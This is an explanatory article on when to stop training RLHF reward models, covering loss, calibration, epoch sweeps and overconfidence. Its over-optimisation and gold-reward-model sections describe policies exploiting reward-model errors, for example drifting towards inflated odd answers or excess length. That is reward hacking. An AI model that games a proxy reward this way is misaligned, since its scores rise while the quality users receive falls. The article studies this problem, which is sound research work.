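# When to stop training a reward model, and what overtraining does to the policy trained on it

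## Reward models, preference data and the meaning of overtraining

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots in qualities that no program can check directly, such as helpfulness or tone. They first fit the reward model to human choices between answers, then train a language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers use an AI judge instead of people to make the choices, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

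A reward model needs enough training to rank answers well, but too much can harm it in more than one way. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting. But people also use "overtrained" to describe other problems, which a developer who watches only for overfitting can miss.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

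Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not how much better the second answer was or whether the annotator chose it for its facts or its length.

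To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that produces one score. Training then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

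P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 4 means 98%. In training, the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(margin)

The loss is almost zero for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and roughly the size of the margin for a pair that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

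The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any probability. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, this means a single score can't be read as the probability that an answer is good.

In the second stage a language model, now called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the sensible language model it started as. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, and the quantity to maximise becomes

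average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, a one-point lead over another answer raises an answer's relative odds about sevenfold, and a four-point lead raises them about 3,000-fold. The policy therefore depends on the size of the margins as well as their direction.

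Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy on it. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every score by four would not change which answer is chosen.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers train the policy on the result. They still use learned reward models where no such check exists. In the final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the policy answers 75,815 prompts from a public dialogue dataset, and the reward for each answer is the score from an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a penalty for length.

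### Accuracy, loss and calibration can part

Developers judge a reward model on preference pairs held out of its training data. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Held-out loss is the average of −log σ(margin) over the same pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated on pairs if the outcomes to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, so its 80% predictions should be right 80% of the time.

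A reward model's held-out loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly and every margin has size 1, so the correct pairs have margins of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The loss is 0.313 on each correct pair and 1.313 on each wrong one, and the average is 0.7 × 0.313 + 0.3 × 1.313, or about 0.613. If every margin grows to size 4 and the rankings don't change, the loss falls to 0.018 on each correct pair but rises to 4.018 on each wrong one, and the average rises to about 1.218.

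| Size of every margin | Probability given to the higher-scoring answer | Accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin flip) | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 0.613 |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 1.218 |

The stretched reward model has a much higher loss than a model that gives every pair even odds, even though its accuracy is 20 points higher and was not changed by the stretch. The loss is high because the model assigns 98% probability to choices that are right 70% of the time. At this accuracy, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 70%. Above a margin of about 1.8, the loss is higher than that of the even-odds model.

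Loss can rise while accuracy improves. If the reward model with margins of 4 ranked 75 pairs correctly instead of 70, its loss would be about 1.018, still far higher than the 0.613 of the less accurate model with margins of 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting as measured by held-out loss. An image classifier's loss, like a reward model's, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so the same arithmetic applies.

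A well-calibrated reward model isn't necessarily useful either. One that gave every pair even odds would be perfectly calibrated if the two answers came in random order, but it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Among reward models that people use, though, calibration and usefulness tend to go together. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the reward model must pick the best of four answers, and found that it correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with the overall score. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise formatting constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because one small slip makes such an answer wrong, so confidence is a weaker sign of correctness.

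### Overfitting, overconfidence and over-optimisation

A reward model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training pairs but worsens its predictions on held-out pairs. Whether the predictions have worsened can depend on the measure. The image classifier above was overfitting by its loss while its error rate was still improving, so anyone who reports that a reward model overfits after a certain number of steps has to name the measure they used.

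Overconfidence means that the predicted probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. It often occurs with overfitting, but it is a separate problem with a different fix. Dividing every score in the example by about 4.7 would bring the margins of 4 back to 0.85 and the loss back to 0.611, with no retraining. If a reward model had memorised mistaken labels and now ranked new pairs in the wrong order, the same division would make its probabilities less extreme but would not correct its rankings.

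Over-optimisation happens to the policy. As training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers rises for a time and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data. In over-optimisation, the policy really does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right goal. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, also separate "reward overfitting" from "reward overoptimization", but trace both to comparisons with too little coverage in the data. The two are also related at a more abstract level. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

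Still, a policy can over-optimise a reward model that has not overfitted. For example, a reward model might rank ordinary answers well but give five points too many to one odd kind of answer, which the starting policy produces once in 1,000 attempts. About one held-out pair in 500 would contain such an answer. Even if the reward model got all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy would drop by 0.2 percentage points and its loss would rise by about 0.01. No one would notice changes that small, and the held-out loss could still be at its lowest point in the training run.

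Optimisation can make the rare answer common. Best-of-n with n = 4 will include one of the odd answers about 0.4% of the time. With n = 1,000 it will include one 63% of the time, and will usually select it because of its inflated score. Policy training can increase the odd answer's share even more. If all other answers score about the same, the exact solution given earlier raises that share from 0.1% to about 96% with β at 0.5. With β at 2, the share rises only to about 1%.

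Liu and colleagues explain in statistical terms that what matters is the reward model's error on the answers that optimisation selects, which can be large even when the average error over the comparison data is small. The policy also changes what the reward model has to judge, since it begins to write answers that were rare or absent in the training pairs. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. More careful stopping cannot remove this kind of error, because the held-out pairs contain no counterexamples. Overtraining may add errors of its own, and experiments are needed to find out how much those affect the policy.

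### The gold reward model set-up

Such experiments need a measure of true quality, and collecting enough human labels is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept 10% to compute held-out loss. They then optimised policies against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy's errors.

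This convenient set-up has drawbacks, particularly for studying overtraining. The gold model always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contain none of the contradictions that human annotators produce, and a proxy that memorises the labels does not memorise any mistakes. The labels also do not record how strongly the gold model preferred one answer. According to the paper, this leaves them miscalibrated, so the team rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards to correct for it. The set-up also does not capture any gap between the labels and what people really want.

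### Which checkpoint to hand over

Developers periodically save checkpoints of the reward model during training and must choose one for policy training, but different measures may rank the checkpoints differently. Suppose an early checkpoint ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly with margins of 1, and a later one ranks 75% correctly with margins of 4. The early checkpoint has lower held-out loss despite its lower accuracy. The choice also depends on how the model will be used. Wide margins are harmless in themselves for best-of-n, but in policy training with a fixed β they act like a weaker KL penalty.

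A reward model that scores higher on an accuracy benchmark does not always produce a better policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words instead of returning only a score. The two had similar benchmark accuracy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found scores on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy, useful overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), one reason accuracy can mislead is that it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some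 do the policy no harm and a few even help it. Weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of the policy's performance, though the correlation could still be weak.

All of these comparisons are between different reward models, often of different sizes or designs. Checkpoints from a single run share their architecture and data, and accuracy might be a better or worse guide among them. In the gold set-up, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss stand up equally well to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data, which slightly supports using held-out loss as a guide. A direct test would train a policy on each checkpoint and have an independent judge compare the answers. That repeats the most demanding part of the process for every checkpoint, so in practice developers choose by a signal that is easier to get from the reward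 model itself.

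## What happens to loss and accuracy over successive epochs

The advice to train a reward model for one epoch goes back at least to 2022, when OpenAI described how it built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI found that further passes over the comparisons soon made held-out loss worse. Some later experiments favour a second epoch, and in one of them it raised accuracy at most of the settings the team tried. The results differ partly because some teams measured loss and others accuracy, and partly because an epoch can change a network far more at one learning rate than at another.

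### The one-epoch rule

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that by the end. Each batch held 64 prompts, so one epoch took about 500 updates.

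Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the result, but adding epochs quickly made the reward model overfit, "with obvious deterioration in the validation loss" (held-out loss). The paper gives no curve or figures for this, so it's unclear how large the deterioration was or whether accuracy fell too.

Training for one epoch then became the convention. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) lists Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 among the projects that followed it. It also lists several reward models from 2024, including Skywork-Reward, that did well after two or more epochs, but notes that developers who train for longer do not explain what experiments led them to do so.

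### How a single pass can repeat the data

OpenAI also overfitted a reward model within one epoch, when it initially shuffled all its comparison pairs into one dataset. Its labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

This is because each answer in a ranking of K appears in K−1 pairs, or eight pairs in a ranking of nine. If those eight pairs land in different batches, the network updates on the same text eight times. The top-ranked answer wins all eight of its pairs, so after a few of them the network can predict the rest by recognising the text, without having learned anything about what makes an answer good.

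The pairs also carry less information than their number suggests. If A beat B and B beat C, the ranking implies that A beat C. Eight comparisons between neighbours determine the order of nine answers, and the other 28 comparisons follow from them.

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. For a prompt with nine answers, the network computes nine scores, takes the 36 margins between them and averages the 36 losses. That average contributes to a single update, and the prompt is not used again until the next epoch. Each answer still takes part in eight comparisons, but all eight use the same weights, so training on one cannot affect the loss on the others. The method also saves computation, because the network processes each answer once instead of once per comparison. The paper reports that held-out accuracy and loss both improved considerably,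 but again gives no numbers.

This comparison did not isolate the effect of repetition. In the shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine answers counted six times as much as one with four, whereas the new method weighted all prompts equally. The number of updates per epoch may also have changed. Repetition is still the most plausible explanation, because the same reward model also overfitted when the team ran more epochs.

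The number of epochs therefore doesn't always equal the number of times the network has trained on each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models for two epochs on Nvidia's dataset of the same name, which has just two answers for each of its 10,681 prompts. Those networks trained on each answer twice, while a network could train on the same answer eight times in one epoch of OpenAI's shuffled data.

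### Loss and accuracy over several epochs

Zhu and colleagues published training curves for reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, after replacing the human labels with labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and each batch held 128 pairs. All three models began to overfit after one to two epochs, as measured by held-out loss, despite a 24-fold range in size.

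Accuracy on that dataset also dropped. But when the team repeated the experiment with the same settings on comparisons of summaries, accuracy hardly fell. So the damage from extra epochs depends on the data too, although the paper doesn't identify which property of the data matters.

The same paper gives a theoretical reason why very short training can work. It considers a simplified case in which every answer has its own adjustable score, all scores start equal, and training takes one step using the whole dataset. After that step, the difference between the scores of answers a and b is

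r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)]

where α is the step size. Suppose that A is truly better than B and C by one point, and that B and C are equally good. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times, and A wins about 731 of those comparisons. It compares A with C only once, and C happens to win. After one step the scores are proportional to 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C. A is comfortably ahead, and C's lucky win has hardly any effect.

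If training continues until the loss stops falling, C ends up infinitely far ahead of A, because a wider margin always lowers the loss on the one comparison between them. The first step gives little weight to answers with little evidence behind them, and longer training removes that protection. But even one step wrongly puts C well above B when the two are equally good. In a real reward model, all answers share the same weights, and an epoch contains hundreds or thousands of steps. The theorem helps explain why stopping early can help, but it doesn't show how many epochs are safe.

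In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) built reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets: answers to web questions, answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues. They normally trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which took one to two epochs. For a separate analysis they continued to five epochs, and accuracy did not fall significantly.

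They did not report the loss for those five epochs. It may have risen even though accuracy held, so this result doesn't contradict the one from OpenAI. There is also some evidence that the five epochs changed these models less than one might expect. The team recorded the margin on every training pair from the second epoch to the fifth, and for most pairs the average was close to zero. A reward model that had memorised its training pairs would have had clear positive margins on most of them.

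### Training fewer of the weights

One reason may be that Singhal and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They describe merging such matrices into their reward models before policy training. LoRA gives a network far fewer trainable parameters with which to memorise its data.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, settled on two epochs when training with LoRA. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, held-out loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. When they trained all the weights, they stopped after one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting.

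They did not publish a curve for full training, and they changed other settings at the same time, lowering the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and raising the batch size to 512. With 400,000 pairs, batches of 16 give 25,000 updates per epoch, while batches of 512 give fewer than 800. The choice of one epoch looks sensible, but it doesn't show how many extra epochs LoRA makes safe.

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether changing the network's existing features helps at all. They froze one network, trained only a scoring layer on top of it, and compared it with a reward model trained in the usual way. They tested both models on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data and on HHH-Alignment, a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

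| Training pairs | Same source, frozen | Same source, trained | HHH-Alignment, frozen | HHH-Alignment, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the network instead of leaving it frozen raised accuracy on familiar data by 3.9 points but lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points. The two models scored about the same on MT-Bench, another outside test. The paper's explanation is that the new scoring layer starts with random weights, and fitting it can distort useful features the network learned in its original training. With 40,000 pairs or more, the trained network did better on all the tests.

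So the same change to the weights can be worthwhile with a large dataset and harmful with a small one. In the 8,000-pair case, a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in performance elsewhere.

### The RewardBench 2 sweep

The most useful comparison of epochs comes from Malik and colleagues, who also varied the learning rate. They trained 120 reward models and scored them on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. Their first experiments mainly started from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The preference data were either the Tulu mix, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, or the Skywork mix, with 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The table shows average scores over the benchmark's six parts.

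| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch raised the score by about three points. A third made no difference at the lowest rate and lowered the score by 1.6 points at the middle one. At the highest rate, each extra epoch lowered the score by about three points, and even the one-epoch model scored below the one-epoch models at the other two rates. Testing only the highest rate would have suggested that the one-epoch rule was right, or that even one epoch was too many.

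The gains in the last two rows are too small to mean much. Two of the team's reward models had the same listed settings but scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a difference of one point could easily be chance. The three-point changes are less likely to be chance, and another pair of models supports them. Both models in that pair started from a later version of Tulu 3 and were trained on both datasets together at the lowest learning rate. The score rose from 64.8 after one epoch to 68.7 after two.

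The team dropped the three-epoch option after this sweep and trained its remaining models for one or two epochs. It then picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data. Eight of the 18 had trained for two epochs, so a second epoch was often worth trying but didn't always help. Extra epochs also didn't necessarily hurt the policies that the team later trained on these reward models.

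OpenAI's warning and these results can both be right, because a second epoch could have improved the rankings while making the loss worse. RewardBench 2 mostly measures accuracy, and Malik and colleagues do not report held-out loss for the sweep. The labels may also matter. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed many of the labels. A single AI judge is probably more consistent, and training on consistent labels a second time may do less harm.

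Training on new pairs also seems to help more than a second epoch on the same ones. A model that started from Tulu 3 8B and made one pass over both the Tulu and Skywork datasets, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, scored 67.9. Two passes over the Tulu data alone gave 63.5, and two over the Skywork data gave 66.7. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in quality and subject as well as size, but training on only part of either dataset also lowered the scores.

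### Regression and generative reward models

All the epoch comparisons so far concern Bradley–Terry reward models. Wang and colleagues instead trained a regression reward model on HelpSteer2, where at least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The model learned to predict these ratings, and its loss is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the actual one.

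Regression removes one source of risk in long training. If the average rating is 3.2, the loss is zero when the model predicts 3.2 and rises if it predicts anything higher. The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches a minimum on a correctly ranked pair, because widening the margin always lowers it slightly. A regression model can still memorise mistaken ratings. HelpSteer2 reduced that risk by discarding about half of all annotations, including those where annotators disagreed by more than two points about how helpful an answer was.

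The team trained its models for two epochs and kept the checkpoints with the lowest held-out loss. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on the original RewardBench, and one with 340 billion scored 92.0%. These are strong results for models trained on about 10,000 pairs. But the paper doesn't compare different numbers of epochs, so it isn't evidence that regression models tolerate longer training than Bradley–Terry models do.

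For generative reward models, which write out their judgements, the closest evidence comes from another part of the InstructGPT project. Before training any policy against the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models for 16 epochs to imitate answers written by people. Held-out loss began to worsen after one epoch, but human ratings of the models' answers and scores from the reward model kept improving.

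Those models wrote answers rather than judging them, so the result may not apply to reward models. It does show that a text-generating model's loss can rise without its output getting worse. Rising loss is riskier to ignore in a Bradley–Terry reward model, because policy training uses the size of the model's scores directly.

### What the number of epochs stands for

Wang and colleagues also trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on three older datasets for comparison. They trained for one epoch on each of the two larger datasets and two epochs on the smallest, to roughly offset the difference in size.

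That total varies greatly among recipes that use one or two epochs. The update counts below are calculated from dataset and batch sizes.

| Recipe | Method | Epochs | Learning rate | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | about 500 |
| Wang and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | Regression | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | at most 320 |
| Singhal and colleagues, Stack Exchange data | Bradley–Terry with LoRA | 1–2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 12,500 per epoch |
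| Yang and colleagues, 400,000 pairs | Bradley–Terry with LoRA | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 50,000 |

Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. The actual distance is shorter because learning rates usually fall during training and successive updates partly cancel out. The LoRA recipes in the table train a different and much smaller set of weights, so their totals aren't directly comparable with the others.

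Within the RewardBench 2 sweep the comparison is fairer. The nine Tulu runs in the first three rows of that table share a starting model and a dataset. If they also share a batch size, the limit is proportional to the learning rate times the number of epochs. Here they are in order of that product:

| Learning rate × epochs, in units of 10⁻⁶ | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 epoch | 57.2 |
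| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 epochs | 60.1 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 60.0 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 epoch | 60.0 |
| 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 2 epochs | 63.5 |
| 9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 61.9 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1 epoch | 55.6 |
| 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 2 epochs | 52.9 |
| 60 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 3 epochs | 49.8 |

As the product of learning rate and epochs increases, the scores rise to a peak at 6 and then fall, with only a trivial dip on the way up. Three epochs at the lowest learning rate and one epoch at the middle rate have the same product and got the same score. With only nine runs, some of this regularity may be luck, and the best product would surely be different for another model or dataset. But the pattern suggests that much of the apparent effect of epochs comes from how far the weights have moved.

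The distance the weights move can't be the whole explanation, though. In OpenAI's experiments, a learning rate 50% higher would have let the weights move 50% further in one epoch, and it did no noticeable harm. Extra epochs also let the weights move further, but on pairs the network had already seen, and they quickly did harm. Repetition is also why the shuffled rankings caused trouble within a single epoch. Moving a long way on fresh pairs is safer than moving just as far on repeated ones, because the network can't lower its loss on a fresh pair by memorizing it.

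An epoch count from someone else's recipe is of little use without the learning rate, the number of distinct pairs, the number of times each answer appears and the share of the weights that were trained. Even then, whole epochs can be too coarse a unit. At the highest learning rate in the RewardBench 2 sweep, the reward model was already doing poorly after one epoch, and its best checkpoint may have come partway through that epoch.

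## Why continued training makes the scores overconfident

Once a reward model ranks a training pair correctly, it can still lower its loss by widening the gap between the two scores, without learning anything more about good answers. Long training can therefore push its predicted probabilities towards 0% and 100%, whether or not the evidence supports that confidence.

### A loss with no lowest point

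Suppose the training data contain a single pair, always with the same label. If d is the margin, the loss −log σ(d) has slope −σ(−d), which is negative for every d. Widening the margin therefore always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

To see how fast the margin grows, treat training as a continuous process in which d moves downhill at a speed equal to the steepness of the loss:

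d′ = σ(−d) = 1 / (1 + e^d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^d gives (1 + e^d) d′ = 1. The left-hand side is the rate of change of e^d + d, so that quantity rises by one in each unit of training time t. It equals 1 when the margin is 0, so a margin that starts at 0 follows

e^d + d = t + 1

| Probability given to the preferred answer | Margin | Training time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
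| 75% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.288 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10.2 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 103 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,005 | 0.001 |

Reaching 99% takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes about ten times as many as 99%. After a long time the margin is roughly the logarithm of t, so it keeps growing, but slowly. In real training, the learning rate usually falls towards zero by the end of a run, which stops the growth. But Adam divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so the margin's growth may slow less than in the table.

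When repeated comparisons of the same two answers disagree, their contradictory labels give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, which corresponds to a margin of about 1. But if the answers in a dataset can be split into two groups, and one group won every comparison between them, the best-fitting gap between the two groups' scores is infinite. A single answer that won its only comparison is enough to form such a group. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) also describes preference probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure, and proves that adding a prior to its version of the loss gives it a finite optimum.

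### One lucky win

Zhu and colleagues use the example of answers A, B and C from the previous section to explain why reward models overfit. They call it a three-armed bandit, after a slot machine with three levers that pay out differently. A is the best answer. It is compared with B 1,000 times but with C only once.

C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, because 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. If C wins, full training gives it an infinite lead over A. If A wins, the order is right but the lead is still infinite, even though the true probability of preferring A is only 73%.

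The damage takes time to appear, as the table below shows for the case where C wins. The values are calculated for gradient descent on the average loss with a step size of 1. The last column gives the expected loss on new comparisons between A and C.

| Steps | Predicted chance that A beats B | Predicted chance that C beats A | Loss on new A–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 44% | 0.65 |
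| 10 | 73% | 38% | 0.61 |
| 600 | 73% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7,400 | 73% | 90% | 1.71 |
| 69,000 | 73% | 99% | 3.37 |
| True scores | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |

The model learns the difference between A and B in about ten steps. After that, the 731 comparisons that A won and the 269 that it lost have equal and opposite effects on the margin, so they cancel out. Nothing offsets the single comparison with C, so C's score keeps rising and overtakes A's after about 600 steps. Stopping between step 10 and step 600 would leave A, the right answer, with the highest score.

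Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 2.2. For any n above 500, they construct a case with n comparisons, each between A and C with probability 1/n and otherwise between A and B. The probability that exactly one comparison is between A and C is at least 0.36, and C wins it with probability at least 0.26. So there is at least a 9% chance that the fully trained model scores C infinitely far above A, and that its expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount.

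As the number of rarely seen answers grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one will win by luck. If ten answers with true scores of 0 were each compared with A once, the chance that at least one of them beat A would be 96%.

The theorem assumes that every answer has its own score, that scores have no upper limit, and that training continues until the loss stops falling. It also lets the data become more lopsided as n grows, so that C never gets more than about one comparison. If each pair instead kept a fixed share of a growing dataset, the fitted scores would converge to the true ones. The theorem shows that a bad case exists for every n, but it doesn't show how often real datasets resemble it.

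The loss can grow arbitrarily large, but only long after the ranking goes wrong. Only about one comparison in 1,000 involves C, so even after 69,000 steps the loss over all comparisons is 0.003 higher than with the true scores. Raising it by 1 would take a margin of about 1,370, which plain gradient descent would need something like e^1370 steps to reach. A developer watching the average held-out loss would see almost nothing wrong while the model ranked the wrong answer first.

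In a simulation with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 answers, Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss equally over all possible pairs, so rarely compared answers counted as much as the others. By that measure, ordinary training did overfit. But they ran only one random seed, and the result depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

### Why the first step is cautious

Theorem 3.1 from the previous section explains why the early steps do so much better. All scores start equal, so each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. C's single win therefore has very little effect on the scores compared with A's hundreds of net wins.

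Zhu and colleagues compare this with pessimism, a family of methods that deduct points from answers with little evidence behind them. The resemblance is only partial, because an answer that stays near its starting score ranks in the middle, below answers that have won more often than they lost and above those that have lost more often. After ten steps, the model gives A only a 62% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 73%, and it still ranks C well above B.

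Stopping after one step can also put well-tested answers in the wrong order, because the first step scores answers by net wins rather than win rate. Suppose D beats B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and E beats B in 90 of 100. D has 200 net wins and E has 80, so one step ranks D higher, even though E wins 90% of the time and D only 60%. With enough further training, E ends up 2.2 points above B and D only 0.4. The extra steps that correct this order also raise C's score above A's.

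### Disagreement between labellers

In the bandit, contradictory labels limit the margin between A and B because the same two answers are compared many times. Most preference datasets give each pair only one label, so no pair has contradictory labels even when labellers would disagree about it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally contested, and each labeller chose the more popular answer with probability q, two labellers would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives q ≈ 0.84, so about 16% of the labels would favour the less popular answer. The disagreement could also be spread unevenly. For example, labellers might all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%.

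When all pairs are equally contested, the right margin is about 1.65 in favour of the more popular answer. A model with that margin on every pair would have an average loss of 0.44. No model can do better on fresh labels, because it can't predict which labeller will disagree. If the training loss falls well below 0.44, the model must be fitting the individual labels of pairs it has already seen.

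The size of the gradients helps explain when this begins. At a margin of 1.65, a pair with a minority label produces a gradient about five times as large as a pair with a majority label, because the model's prediction is much further from the label. Majority labels are about five times as common, so the gradients from the two groups cancel for any feature that all the pairs share. They don't cancel for details found in only one pair, such as an unusual phrase, so further training can use those details to fit each label separately.

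Memorising majority labels makes the model too confident on its training pairs. Memorising minority labels also makes it rank them the wrong way round, and the error can spread to new answers that share details with those pairs.

### From separate scores to shared features

The bandit has a separate score for each answer, which could never work in a real reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that uses the same formula. The Arena data it cites contain more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward-modelling dataset typically contains N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears once.

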